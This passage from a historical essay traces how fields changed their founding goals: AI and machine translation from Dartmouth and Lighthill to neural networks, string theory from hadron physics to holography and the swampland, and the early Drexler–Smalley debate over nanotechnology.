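ALPAC narrowed the goal and published its reasons. Weaver had wanted to help people read foreign work, and in 1966 human translators with better glossaries did this better than machines. For the American agencies, the change was a fairly good example of refocusing. It was less suitable as a verdict on the whole field, because the committee had considered only the agencies' needs, mainly for translations from Russian.

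### The Dartmouth proposal

The founders of AI had a much larger aim. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for money to bring ten people together for two months. The founders started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer.

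The topics included "neuron nets", arrangements of artificial nerve cells that could form concepts. According to the proposal, existing machines might be too slow and too small, but the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This judgement about computing power later proved very important. Over the next fifteen years, most of the prominent programs applied explicit rules to symbols and searched through the possible results.

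### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. He spent two months on the review. The council published his survey, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill thought that researchers had failed to appreciate the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. In chess, if a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 ways for each side to make one move and 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, ways for each side to make five. A computer thirty times faster can look only one player's move further ahead. Programs that prove theorems or plan actions face the same kind of growth.

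In Lighthill's account, programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when their programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, worked well for this reason. Chess programs had reached the level of an English county club player by scoring positions with methods drawn entirely from human experience. He concluded that the field's main long-term goal, a program that could solve many kinds of problems, was no closer. He also expected the field to split over the next twenty-five years, as practical automation joined engineering and models of the mind joined psychology and neurobiology.

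The best counterexample was Terry Winograd's program, which discussed in ordinary English the coloured blocks it was moving around an imaginary table. Lighthill praised this work warmly, but pointed out that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about such a small world.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that Lighthill had misdescribed basic AI research as a bridge between other subjects, when it had its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. McCarthy (1974), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, agreed, and added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and normally used the word "heuristic" for a device that reduces it. This was a fair correction, but it did not show that anyone could reduce the explosion enough for a general program. McCarthy himself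 called AI "only moderately successful" so far, and complained about papers that announced a new feat without explaining how the program did it.

In the same review, McCarthy defended the goal but misjudged the methods. He wrote that statistical decision theory had proved to have little relevance to AI, and he doubted that Donald Hebb's cell assemblies, groups of nerve cells that form as connections strengthen with use, would learn much without additional organisation. Yet the approach that later revived the founding goal combined statistics with networks that learn by changing their connections.

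Lighthill's survey led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. American military funders also became less generous in the 1970s. Researchers now call such periods "AI winters".

### Expert systems and separate subfields

Many researchers drew the same lesson from DENDRAL as Lighthill had, and wrote expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, at Stanford, used several hundred rules to identify blood infections and suggest treatments. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Companies invested heavily in the early 1980s, but found that the rules were expensive to maintain and the systems failed outside their narrow subjects. A second AI winter began late in the decade. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc, whose staff wrote common-sense facts into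 a computer by hand. Cyc came close to being the encyclopaedia that Bar-Hillel had ridiculed, and after decades of work it had not produced general intelligence.

Meanwhile speech recognition, computer vision, translation and robotics became largely separate subfields, much as Lighthill had forecast. Each had its own conferences and proxy tasks. Speech researchers measured the percentage of words a program got wrong. From the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had competing groups test their programs on the same recordings, which made exaggerated claims easier to detect.

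IBM's speech researchers brought statistics back to translation. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Peter Brown and colleagues used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their method searches for the English sentence e that maximizes P(e) × P(f | e). P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English, and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. Computers can estimate both from large collections of text. This was a mathematical version of Weaver's idea that a foreign text is English in code. In 2002 another IBM group published BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with human translations.

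Researchers could now measure their progress every year, but they had no way to measure whether they were getting closer to a general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, twenty-five years after Lighthill wrote his survey, but it could only play chess.

### Calls for the old aim

Some of the older researchers objected. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had worked on one of the first mobile robots in the 1960s, published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* in 2005. He argued that human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the jobs people do for pay, and proposed to measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. He wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn and be taught, rather than a special program for each job.

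The narrower work had kept the name "artificial intelligence", much as the March of Dimes had kept its name for new work, so other researchers who wanted to pursue the founding goal adopted a new name. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin called their 2007 collection of papers *Artificial General Intelligence*, a term Shane Legg had suggested to Goertzel. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, used a measure close to Nilsson's in its 2018 charter, which defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

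These protests sustained interest in the goal and helped attract people and money, but they did not supply the method. Goertzel's own design at the time combined many hand-built components for reasoning and learning.

### The return through neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units whose connections have numerical strengths, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights to reduce errors in the network's output. The idea is as old as AI, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not compute some basic functions, and interest declined. A better training method became widely known in 1986, but only a minority of AI researchers worked on neural networks for most of the next twenty-five years.

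In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled images from the ImageNet collection. The network made errors on about 15 percent of the test images, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry. Computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks, and translation researchers followed. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, and reported its BLEU scores.

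Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Information about the sizes of boxes and pens helps the model predict what follows a sentence about a toy box in a pen. Training stores a great deal of such information in the model's weights, although nobody writes it down as a list of facts. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that people would have to enter it. Weaver's N also grew, from a few words to the length of a book. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate although its developers had not trained it specifically to do so. Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth but wrong output still applies, because language models also make errors in fluent prose.

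Neural networks made the combinatorial explosion less of an obstacle, without eliminating it, because a trained network can estimate which few possibilities are worth examining. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used networks to select moves and evaluate positions while it searched.

By late 2026 the strongest general-purpose models can translate, write software and use computers for people. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. They still do some kinds of open-ended research badly. People in the field disagree about whether this already counts as general intelligence, but few would now say, as Lighthill did, that the goal is no closer than before.

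### Whether narrowing helped or delayed the goal

Much of what the neural network researchers needed came from people with narrower aims. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had built for other purposes. Translation researchers had collected matching texts in two languages and agreed on a score for translation quality, so "Attention Is All You Need" could quickly show that the transformer worked better. ALPAC had put evaluation methods first on its list of practical work, and Hutchins reports that ALPAC's own evaluation study influenced many later ones. But not every kind of narrowing was justified in this way, since expert systems took years of effort and contributed little to the methods that eventually succeeded.

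One argument is that AI research might have succeeded sooner if the field had kept its general aim, instead of narrowing it, and had backed learning. The Dartmouth proposal listed neural networks as a topic in 1955, but funders and leading researchers then spent decades on other methods, and people who worked on networks had trouble getting money and publishing papers.

But early computers were far too slow. The 2012 image network had about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images, each used about 90 times. Even at one multiplication per weight each time an image was used, that is about 6.5 quadrillion multiplications. The IBM 701 of 1954 could do 2,000 a second, so it would have needed about 100,000 years. Researchers could not have trained such a network in the 1970s either. Cheap graphics processors that could do this work, developed mainly for video games, became available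 only a few years before 2012, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. The delay was therefore probably years rather than decades, unless greater belief in neural networks would also have led people to build the data and hardware sooner. That is possible, but hard to test.

McCarthy's review shows that keeping the general aim would not have been enough to choose the right method. It probably mattered more that a few groups kept working on neural networks while the approach was unfashionable, and that shared tests let them prove their case to skeptics.

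AI researchers returned mainly to the practical part of the founding goal. The Dartmouth group had expected to make machines intelligent by first describing intelligence precisely, and in 1974 McCarthy still considered the study of how problem solving works the main scientific activity of AI. Developers of neural networks achieved much of the performance without that description. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has remarked that deep learning set aside the study of cognition, and the field never formally decided to do so.

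## String theory, 1968 to 2026: from a theory of everything to a set of tools

String theory is a branch of theoretical physics in which the smallest constituents of matter are vibrating strings rather than points. Its goal has changed twice. Physicists developed it around 1970 to explain the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and in 1974 two of them proposed using it to explain gravity and every other force instead. Ten years later many physicists hoped it would lead to a single theory of all known particles. That hope faded from the 1990s onward, and most string theorists now pursue smaller aims, often with methods that involve no strings.

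### A theory of the strong force

In the 1960s physicists had a good quantum theory of electromagnetism but none of the strong nuclear force. Accelerators kept producing new hadrons, the particles subject to this force, such as protons and pions. The standard approach was quantum field theory, which treats particles as ripples in fields that fill space. Geoffrey Chew of Berkeley thought field theory would be useless for such a strong force because its successive approximations would not converge. He and Steven Frautschi wanted to derive the outcomes of collisions from general principles, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, an approach they called the bootstrap.

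In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano guessed a formula that did much of what they wanted. In a simplified form it is

A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t).

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures how much momentum the particles exchange, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. A is an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of an outcome. The formula becomes infinite at s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each infinity marks a particle that the collision can briefly create. The formula therefore describes an infinite series of increasingly heavy particles. In 1970 Yoichiro Nambu, Holger Nielsen and Leonard Susskind independently recognised this series as the overtones of a vibrating string.

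The strings had properties that no hadron has. Schwarz (2024), in *From Hadrons to Gravitons via Strings*, lists the main problems. The equations were consistent only in 26 dimensions of space and time, or ten in a later version, and they required particles with no mass, although every hadron has mass. Experiments also suggested that hadrons contain hard, point-like objects, while strings are soft. In 1973 other physicists formulated quantum chromodynamics (QCD), a field theory in which hadrons consist of quarks held together by gluons, and it worked. Within about a year, almost all of the several hundred theorists who had been working on strings stopped working on them.

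### Scherk and Schwarz change the goal

Joël Scherk spent the first half of 1974 visiting John Schwarz at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Schwarz wrote in *The Scientific Contributions of Joel Scherk* (2009) that they kept working on strings because they felt that such compelling mathematics "ought to be good for something". One of the unwanted massless particles had spin 2, a measure of its intrinsic rotation. Physicists already knew that a massless spin-2 particle must carry a force that behaves like gravity in Einstein's general relativity. Scherk and Schwarz proposed that the particle was the graviton, the hypothetical quantum of gravity, and that strings described gravity and all the other forces together. Tamiaki Yoneya, working in Japan, had found the same connection to gravity. He recalls in *Gravity from strings* (2009) that their preprint reached him several months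 after he had submitted his own paper.

To match the known strength of gravity, theorists had to reduce the assumed length of the strings from about 10⁻¹³ centimetres to 10⁻³³. Schwarz noted in *The Early History of String Theory and Supersymmetry* (2012) that this raised the strings' tension by 40 orders of magnitude. The extra dimensions became less of a problem, because in a theory of gravity the shape of space can change, and the surplus dimensions might have curled up too small to see.

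Few research communities have changed their goal as openly as string theorists did. The 1974 paper was titled "Dual Models for Nonhadrons", and Schwarz has written more than once that he and Scherk changed the goal of string theory. Researchers interested in hadrons lost nothing, because physicists had turned to QCD for that problem and were solving it. This was refocusing by the definition used here, though the new goal was much larger than the old one.

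But it also made the theory harder to test. According to *From S-matrix theory to strings* (2024), the experiments that had motivated Veneziano's formula no longer had any bearing on the theory. Within five years, hadron data had shown that strings were wrong as a description of hadrons. Strings of 10⁻³³ centimetres are far too small for any accelerator to detect, and Caltech's *String Theory Emerges from "Almost Nothing"* estimates that a direct test would need a collider the size of a galaxy.

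### Anomaly cancellation and hidden dimensions

Most physicists ignored the proposal for ten years. In 1984, Schwarz and Michael Green showed that string theory passed a test many people had expected it to fail.

The test concerned anomalies. Theories of forces depend on symmetries, which are ways of changing the description without changing the physics. An anomaly occurs when quantum effects break a symmetry that the equations have without them. If the broken symmetry is the one behind a force, the theory gives nonsensical answers, such as probabilities that do not add up to one. This problem can arise in theories that distinguish left from right, as nature does. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, avoids it because the contributions of different particles cancel. One condition for this cancellation is that the electric charges in a family of particles add up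 to zero. Up quarks have charge ⅔ and down quarks −⅓, and each comes in three varieties, so together they contribute +1. The electron contributes −1 and the neutrino 0.

Green and Schwarz calculated the corresponding effects for a string theory whose forces have the symmetry group SO(n), the rotations of an n-dimensional space. The effects come from strings that sweep out a cylinder or a Möbius strip. The dangerous parts of these effects add up to a multiple of n − 32, so they cancel only when n is 32. A more general analysis also allowed a second group, E₈ × E₈. Many physicists saw the fact that there was almost no choice of forces as a sign that the theory was right. David Gross and three colleagues at Princeton soon built a string theory for the second group.

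Theorists still had to explain why nobody sees six of the ten dimensions. A garden hose looks like a line from far away, but an ant on it can also walk around it. In the same way, each point of ordinary space might contain six more dimensions, curled into a tiny closed shape. In 1985 Philip Candelas, Gary Horowitz, Andrew Strominger and Edward Witten found that a class of shapes called Calabi–Yau manifolds would work. These shapes satisfy Einstein's equations for empty space and preserve some supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every particle a partner with a different spin.

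The shape of the extra dimensions determines which particles exist, because it limits how strings can vibrate. In the simplest models, the number of families of particles is half the shape's Euler number, which is calculated from its holes. Nature has three families, so physicists could hope to find a shape that matched and use it to calculate other properties of particles, including the mass of the electron. Most physicists who joined the field knew this as its founding goal. Gross recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Second Life of String Theory* that in the mid-1980s he and his colleagues briefly believed that only one such theory was possible.

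### The dualities of the 1990s

Physicists found five consistent string theories in ten dimensions. In the 1990s they discovered that the five were connected by dualities, exact matches between theories that look different.

The simplest duality concerns a string in a space where one dimension is a circle of radius R. The string can move around the circle, and quantum mechanics allows this motion to have only energies that are multiples of 1/R. The string can also wrap around the circle like a rubber band, and each turn adds energy in proportion to R. If R is replaced by 1/R, in suitable units, the two lists of energies swap and the complete list stays the same, so no experiment with strings could distinguish a very small circle from the corresponding very large one. Other dualities connect a theory in which strings interact strongly with one in which they interact weakly, so a calculation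 that is impossible in one can be easy in the other.

In 1995 Witten proposed that all five theories are limiting cases of a single theory in eleven dimensions, which he called M-theory. This seemed to restore uniqueness, but nobody has written down M-theory's full equations. The dualities also made strings less important, because the same theories contain membranes and other extended objects.

The best result of the period explained the entropy of one kind of black hole. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found that a black hole has an entropy of one quarter of its surface area, in natural units. Entropy normally counts the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, but nobody knew what was arranged in a black hole. In 1996 Strominger and Cumrun Vafa modelled one as a stack of D-branes, the surfaces on which open strings end. They counted the possible configurations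 and obtained the Bekenstein–Hawking formula. Their black hole was highly idealised, and nobody has made the same count for an ordinary black hole formed by a collapsing star.

### The landscape

Physicists had a single theory, but it allowed many possible universes. In the early 2000s, they showed that the theory's six small dimensions have at least 10⁵⁰⁰ possible configurations, together called the landscape (Wolchover, 2026, *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*). These dimensions can form a Calabi–Yau shape with hundreds of holes, and a field similar to a magnetic field can thread each hole in whole-number amounts. With 500 holes and ten possible amounts for each, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, and each gives a universe with different particles and forces.

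A rough calculation shows why having so many solutions prevents string theory from making predictions. The Standard Model contains about 19 quantities that physicists have to measure. Measuring each to ten digits would allow 10¹⁹⁰ possible sets of results. If the 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions were spread evenly across these sets, about 10³¹⁰ of them would fit any given set. Nobody knows whether the spread is even, and nobody can calculate those quantities precisely for even one realistic solution.

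Some string theorists concluded that the quantities have no deeper explanation. If every solution describes a real universe somewhere, observers will find themselves only in one that permits life. Eva Silverstein of Stanford considers this selection effect quite a natural explanation, and counts the landscape in string theory's favour. But accepting it means giving up the 1985 goal of calculating the electron's mass and explaining instead why that can't be done.

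Gross dates the retreat to before the landscape. He told Quanta Magazine that after some point in the early 1990s, "people gave up on trying to connect to the real world". Many physicists still hoped that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would discover the partner particles that supersymmetry requires, but it has found none. The null result removed what had seemed the best chance of evidence supporting string theory. It is weak evidence against the theory itself, since the partners could be too heavy for any accelerator to produce. The particle physicist Matt Strassler made a related point in *Did the LHC Just Rule Out String Theory?!* (2013), arguing that the theory has several separate applications.

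### Gravity from a theory without gravity

In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed a duality that many string theorists went on to study. He conjectured that two theories are the same theory written in different variables. One is a string theory, including gravity, in a five-dimensional space called anti-de Sitter space, with five more dimensions curled up. The other is a quantum field theory in four dimensions, without gravity. The four-dimensional theory can be pictured as lying on the boundary of the five-dimensional space and encoding everything inside it. Physicists call this kind of duality holography because a flat hologram similarly encodes a solid object.

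Every quantity on one side has a counterpart on the other. A hot gas of particles on the boundary corresponds to a black hole in the interior. When the particles interact so strongly that ordinary methods fail, gravity in the interior is weak, and Einstein's equations are enough to calculate how the particles behave.

In 2001 Giuseppe Policastro, Dam Thanh Son and Andrei Starinets used this method to calculate how easily a very hot, strongly interacting fluid flows. They found that its viscosity, relative to its entropy, was far lower than that of any familiar liquid. Collisions of gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory later produced a fluid of quarks and gluons with a viscosity close to the calculated value. The calculation was for a supersymmetric relative of QCD, not QCD itself, so the agreement is only suggestive. Still, physicists were again using string theory to help explain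 the strong force, nearly thirty years after it had failed as a theory of that force. According to Schwarz, it is still an open question whether some string theory is exactly equivalent to QCD.

Nobody has proved Maldacena's conjecture, but it has passed many checks. It would be refuted if physicists calculated the same quantity in both of the theories it equates and got different answers. As a tool for studying real fluids and materials, it would fail if its answers kept disagreeing with measurements. Passing or failing these tests would not show whether nature contains strings. Anti-de Sitter space is quite unlike our universe, whose expansion is accelerating, so holography has not yet provided a theory of gravity in the real world.

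### Pure mathematics

Mathematicians may have gained more from string theory than physicists have. They had long wanted to count the spheres of a given degree, a measure of complexity, that fit inside a Calabi–Yau shape. String theorists had noticed that these shapes come in pairs that give the same physics, which is called mirror symmetry. In 1991 Candelas and three colleagues used this symmetry to turn a hard count on one shape into a manageable calculation on its partner. They predicted 317,206,375 spheres of degree three. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had obtained 2,682,549,425 by computer, but they then found an error in their program, and the corrected result matched the prediction.

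A wrong count would have refuted the prediction, but mathematicians later proved the general formula by their own methods. Contributing to mathematics is the only one of the field's newer aims that regularly leads to proofs. That work still continues, and the Simons Foundation's *Elise LePage* (2026) profiles a young researcher who uses intuition from theoretical physics to develop new mathematics. But a theorem about Calabi–Yau shapes would be true even if space had only three dimensions, so proving one doesn't show that string theory describes the real world.

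### The swampland

Vafa and others have tried to get predictions out of the landscape by asking what all its solutions have in common. If they all share a feature, a universe without that feature would refute string theory, however many solutions there are. In 2005 Vafa introduced the name *swampland* for theories that look consistent at low energies but cannot be part of any quantum theory of gravity. One proposed condition for avoiding the swampland is that gravity must always be the weakest force. Another implies that dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, is unlikely to stay constant forever.

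Accelerator experiments could test some conditions. A reader of Woit's blog post *This Week's Hype, etc* pointed out a December 2024 paper on groups of particles that the weak nuclear force can turn into one another. The paper conjectures that string theory does not allow an isolated new group of five. If that is right, discovering one would rule the theory out.

Dark energy has attracted more attention. In Gizmodo's *What Ever Happened to String Theory?*, Vafa says that he and his colleagues proposed a model in 2019 in which dark energy and dark matter diminish over time. Two large surveys, DESI and DES, have since reported signs that the standard picture, in which dark energy is constant, is wrong, and he considers his model the best fit to their data. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard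 picture either. If the discrepancy holds up, it will be a success for Vafa's approach but a modest one for string theory, because physicists can easily model weakening dark energy without strings.

Vafa also expects a "dark dimension", a single hidden dimension about a thousandth of a millimetre across that only gravity can enter. It would change the strength of gravity at very short distances, and groups in Austria and the United States are preparing tabletop experiments to look for this effect.

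If dark energy turned out to be constant, or the tabletop experiments found nothing, that would undermine those proposals but probably not string theory. The swampland conditions are mostly conjectures, inferred from solutions simple enough to calculate, so a string theorist can give one up and keep the theory. The conditions will be real tests of string theory only when someone derives them from the theory itself. A single well-understood solution that violated a condition would also refute that condition, without any experiment.

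### Deriving strings from general principles

Clifford Cheung of Caltech and others have returned to Chew's bootstrap, this time to ask which assumptions about the world would make string theory unavoidable.

Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, start with how an amplitude behaves at very high energy. If the momentum transfer t stays fixed while s grows, the amplitude behaves like s raised to some power α(t). They prove that wherever this power is a negative integer (with some exceptions), the amplitude for creating very heavy particles has to be zero. To this they add two assumptions:

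- *Ultrasoftness* means that α(t) decreases without limit as t becomes more negative, so that high-energy particles hardly scatter at all. It then passes through infinitely many negative integers, and there are infinitely many zeros.
- *Minimal zeros* means that there are no zeros beyond those that consistency requires.

The amplitude for creating the nth particle on the ladder must then be a product with one factor for each zero. The paper shows that this amplitude is (t + 1)(t + 2)…(t + n), divided by n!, exactly as in Veneziano's formula. A similar argument gives the corresponding formula for closed strings.

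Ultrasoftness was already a well-known property of strings, and the critic Peter Woit called its use here "sophistry". The paper describes minimal zeros as its least conservative condition and says that extra zeros would not be inconsistent. The proof also covers only tree-level amplitudes, which leave out the quantum corrections from particles that appear and vanish during a collision.

Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, assumed less about high energies. They took a field theory without gravity, gave it the largest possible amount of supersymmetry, and asked what corrections it could have at higher energies. Physicists can ordinarily choose the strength of each correction freely, but here the strengths were related. In units where the basic force has strength one, the coefficient a₂,₀ has to equal ⅖ of the square of a₀,₀. The string theory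 values, π⁴/90 for a₂,₀ and π²/6 for a₀,₀, satisfy this relation. Adding standard requirements such as unitarity, the rule that probabilities add up to one, narrowed the range of allowed values toward those of Veneziano's formula.

Wolchover reports that physicists generally find this paper the more striking of the two. It offers numerical evidence, not a proof, that the answer is unique. The result depends on a condition that excludes certain left–right asymmetric terms, and without it the ties between the coefficients disappear. The result is again tree-level, and it assumes more supersymmetry than nature has. In October 2026, *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* described another attempt, which minimises one low-energy quantity. It comes numerically close to Veneziano's formula but does not single it out, and the counterexamples are amplitudes that are not ultrasoft.

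A non-string amplitude that met all the assumptions of one of these papers would refute that paper's claim of uniqueness. If one of the assumptions turned out to be false in nature, the mathematics would still be correct but would not apply to our universe. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, suspects that one of them is false. She told Wolchover that space may fluctuate so violently at the shortest distances that it makes no sense to speak of particles scattering in flat space. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replied that any full theory of quantum gravity should still describe what happens in flat space.

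### Critics and defenders

Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, published the book *Not Even Wrong* in 2006 and restated his argument in IAI TV's *String theory is dead*. String theorists hoped in 1984–85 that only a few consistent ways to hide the extra dimensions would exist, and that one of them would give our universe. Woit argues that there is either no consistent way or so many that the theory can accommodate almost anything. He objects that string theory became more complicated and less predictive as people learned more about it, which he calls "degenerative", a term from Lakatos's philosophy of science. He doesn't demand that a young theory make testable predictions at once.

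Lee Smolin, who helped found the rival approach called loop quantum gravity, criticized string theory for different reasons in *The Trouble with Physics*, also published in 2006. He thought the main lesson of general relativity was that space and time are not a fixed background, yet string theorists usually describe strings moving through a space chosen in advance. He also thought physics departments hired so many string theorists, and so few people with other ideas, that researchers had become bad at noticing the field's errors.

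Sabine Hossenfelder, a former physicist with a popular YouTube channel, objects mainly to the amount of people, time and effort spent on string theory, which she told Hunter, in *How string theory lost its strings*, was not justifiable. In her account, each time the theory ran into trouble, its supporters added something to it, such as supersymmetry or extra dimensions. In 2024 she called it "undead", but weeks later she reviewed one of Cheung's earlier bootstrap papers and said it strengthened the argument for string theory.

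Defenders of string theory concede some of this. Thomas Van Riet, a string theorist at Leuven, told Gizmodo that people promised "the heavens" twenty years ago and that it never made any sense. But he thinks theories can be compared without experiments. A quantum theory of gravity has to pass extremely hard consistency checks, and string theory has passed many of them, including the calculation of black hole entropy. In his view, no rival has achieved a quantum description of gravity. Hirosi Ooguri of Caltech says the ultimate goal is still to unify the two theories and test the result, and that he would accept a negative answer as progress.

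The philosopher Richard Dawid has generalised this defence. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, he proposes that a theory can become probable without tests if decades of searching turn up no workable alternative and the theory keeps explaining things it was not designed to explain. Woit replies that when a theory fails the usual standard, philosophers should not conclude that the standard is at fault.

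Scherk and Schwarz were not looking for gravity, so its appearance in their equations is good evidence of the kind Dawid describes. The lack of alternatives to string theory is weaker evidence if Smolin is right about hiring, because a search that few people were paid to carry out would probably fail even if an alternative existed. The bootstrap papers help a little because their calculations cover all theories that meet stated conditions, but so far those conditions have been too special to settle whether alternatives exist.

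The critics' best-supported claim is that string theory has not reached its goal of 1985. No string theorist has calculated the mass of the electron or explained why there are three families of particles, and few now work on these problems. Sean Carroll, a physicist who studies quantum gravity by other means, told Quanta Magazine that he had asked friends in the field what they were aiming at. He found their answers logical but some steps removed from describing the real universe. He does not mind if that takes generations, as long as they remember that it is the goal.

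### Whether to rename the field

At the annual Strings conference in Princeton in June 2014, Maldacena asked his colleagues whether "string theory" was still the right name for their field. Half-jokingly, he suggested keeping the word "string" as an acronym for "Solid Theoretical Research In Natural Geometric Structures". By that definition, the field would study any mathematical structure that physicists use to describe nature, or a simple extension of one. This would cover everything string theorists do, but it includes no goal that they could fail to reach.

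Silverstein noticed at one of these conferences that she was among the few people giving a talk on string theory itself. David Simmons-Duffin, who calls himself a string theorist mostly in a loose sense, was studying water at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Sylvester James Gates, a pioneer of supersymmetry, prefers the name M-theory and takes the M to stand for "meta". Woit thinks the name "string theory" misleads people because it now means whatever a certain group of theorists is doing.

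The field has kept its old name, as the March of Dimes did. Maldacena told Hunter he didn't think his acronym would ever catch on. The programme of the international string theory conference in Shanghai in July 2026 included black holes, holography, scattering amplitudes and the swampland, according to *国际弦理论大会首次在上海召开* (江, 2026).

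## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2005: from molecular factories to new materials

Most of the people who eventually made up the field of nanotechnology had never shared the goal that made it famous, whereas string theorists changed a goal they had chosen themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in 1986 as the name of a future technology that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. By 2005 governments were spending billions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, but mainly on materials, coatings and components that were simply very small. Drexler's circle received no American government funding.

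### Drexler's molecular factories

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, Drexler was interested in space colonies and what people could build in orbit. In 1977, while following molecular biology, he was struck that living cells run on molecular machines. The ribosome, for example, makes a protein by adding amino acids to a chain one at a time, following instructions copied from a gene. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* calls biology an "irrefutable proof of concept" for building complex things this way. Drexler concluded that engineers could design such machines too, and that some could build others. He published the idea in 1981 and linked it to a largely forgotten 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman about arranging individual atoms.

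In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called the machines assemblers. He expected them to build almost anything without pollution, repair human cells and help people settle the solar system. They would also copy themselves, and if the copying got out of control, they might consume all life on Earth and leave only "gray goo". That same year, he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the public for both the benefits and the dangers. Building assemblers was the founding goal of nanotechnology, and Drexler later renamed that goal molecular manufacturing.

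Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory that would fit on a desk. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine causes a chemical reaction by moving molecules into position. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces Drexler's diagram of one such step. A tool carries a reactive carbon group to a chosen point on the workpiece, where the carbon forms new bonds. The tool twists 90 degrees to break half of the double bond between it and the carbon, then pulls away to break the other half. Conveyors would take the finished parts to larger arms, which would join them into larger parts, and so on up to objects people could hold.

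Drexler expected the factory to be fast because smaller parts can move back and forth more often. A part a million times smaller can make a million times as many movements per second, so he reasoned that each kilogram of machinery would produce a million times as much in the same time.

### Smalley's objections

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley said reading *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into nanotechnology, but he thought assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a machine placing one atom would also have to control all the atoms around it, and would need a "finger" for each. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release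 the atoms they held.

Drexler replied in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the whole exchange in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed handling atoms individually. His machines would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without fingers to hold them. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without such fingers.

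Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that they work only in water, where they cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. A molecule held in a machine touches only the molecule that the machine brings to it, which prevents most unwanted reactions. He had calculated that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that probably very few reactions would work reliably.

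Drexler had the stronger case on fingers, because Smalley's objection applied to a machine Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review ordered by Congress, mentions a protein complex in photosynthesis that does not operate in a watery environment. But Smalley's question about which reactions would work was fair, and in 2003 Drexler could answer it only with calculations.

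### A definition by size

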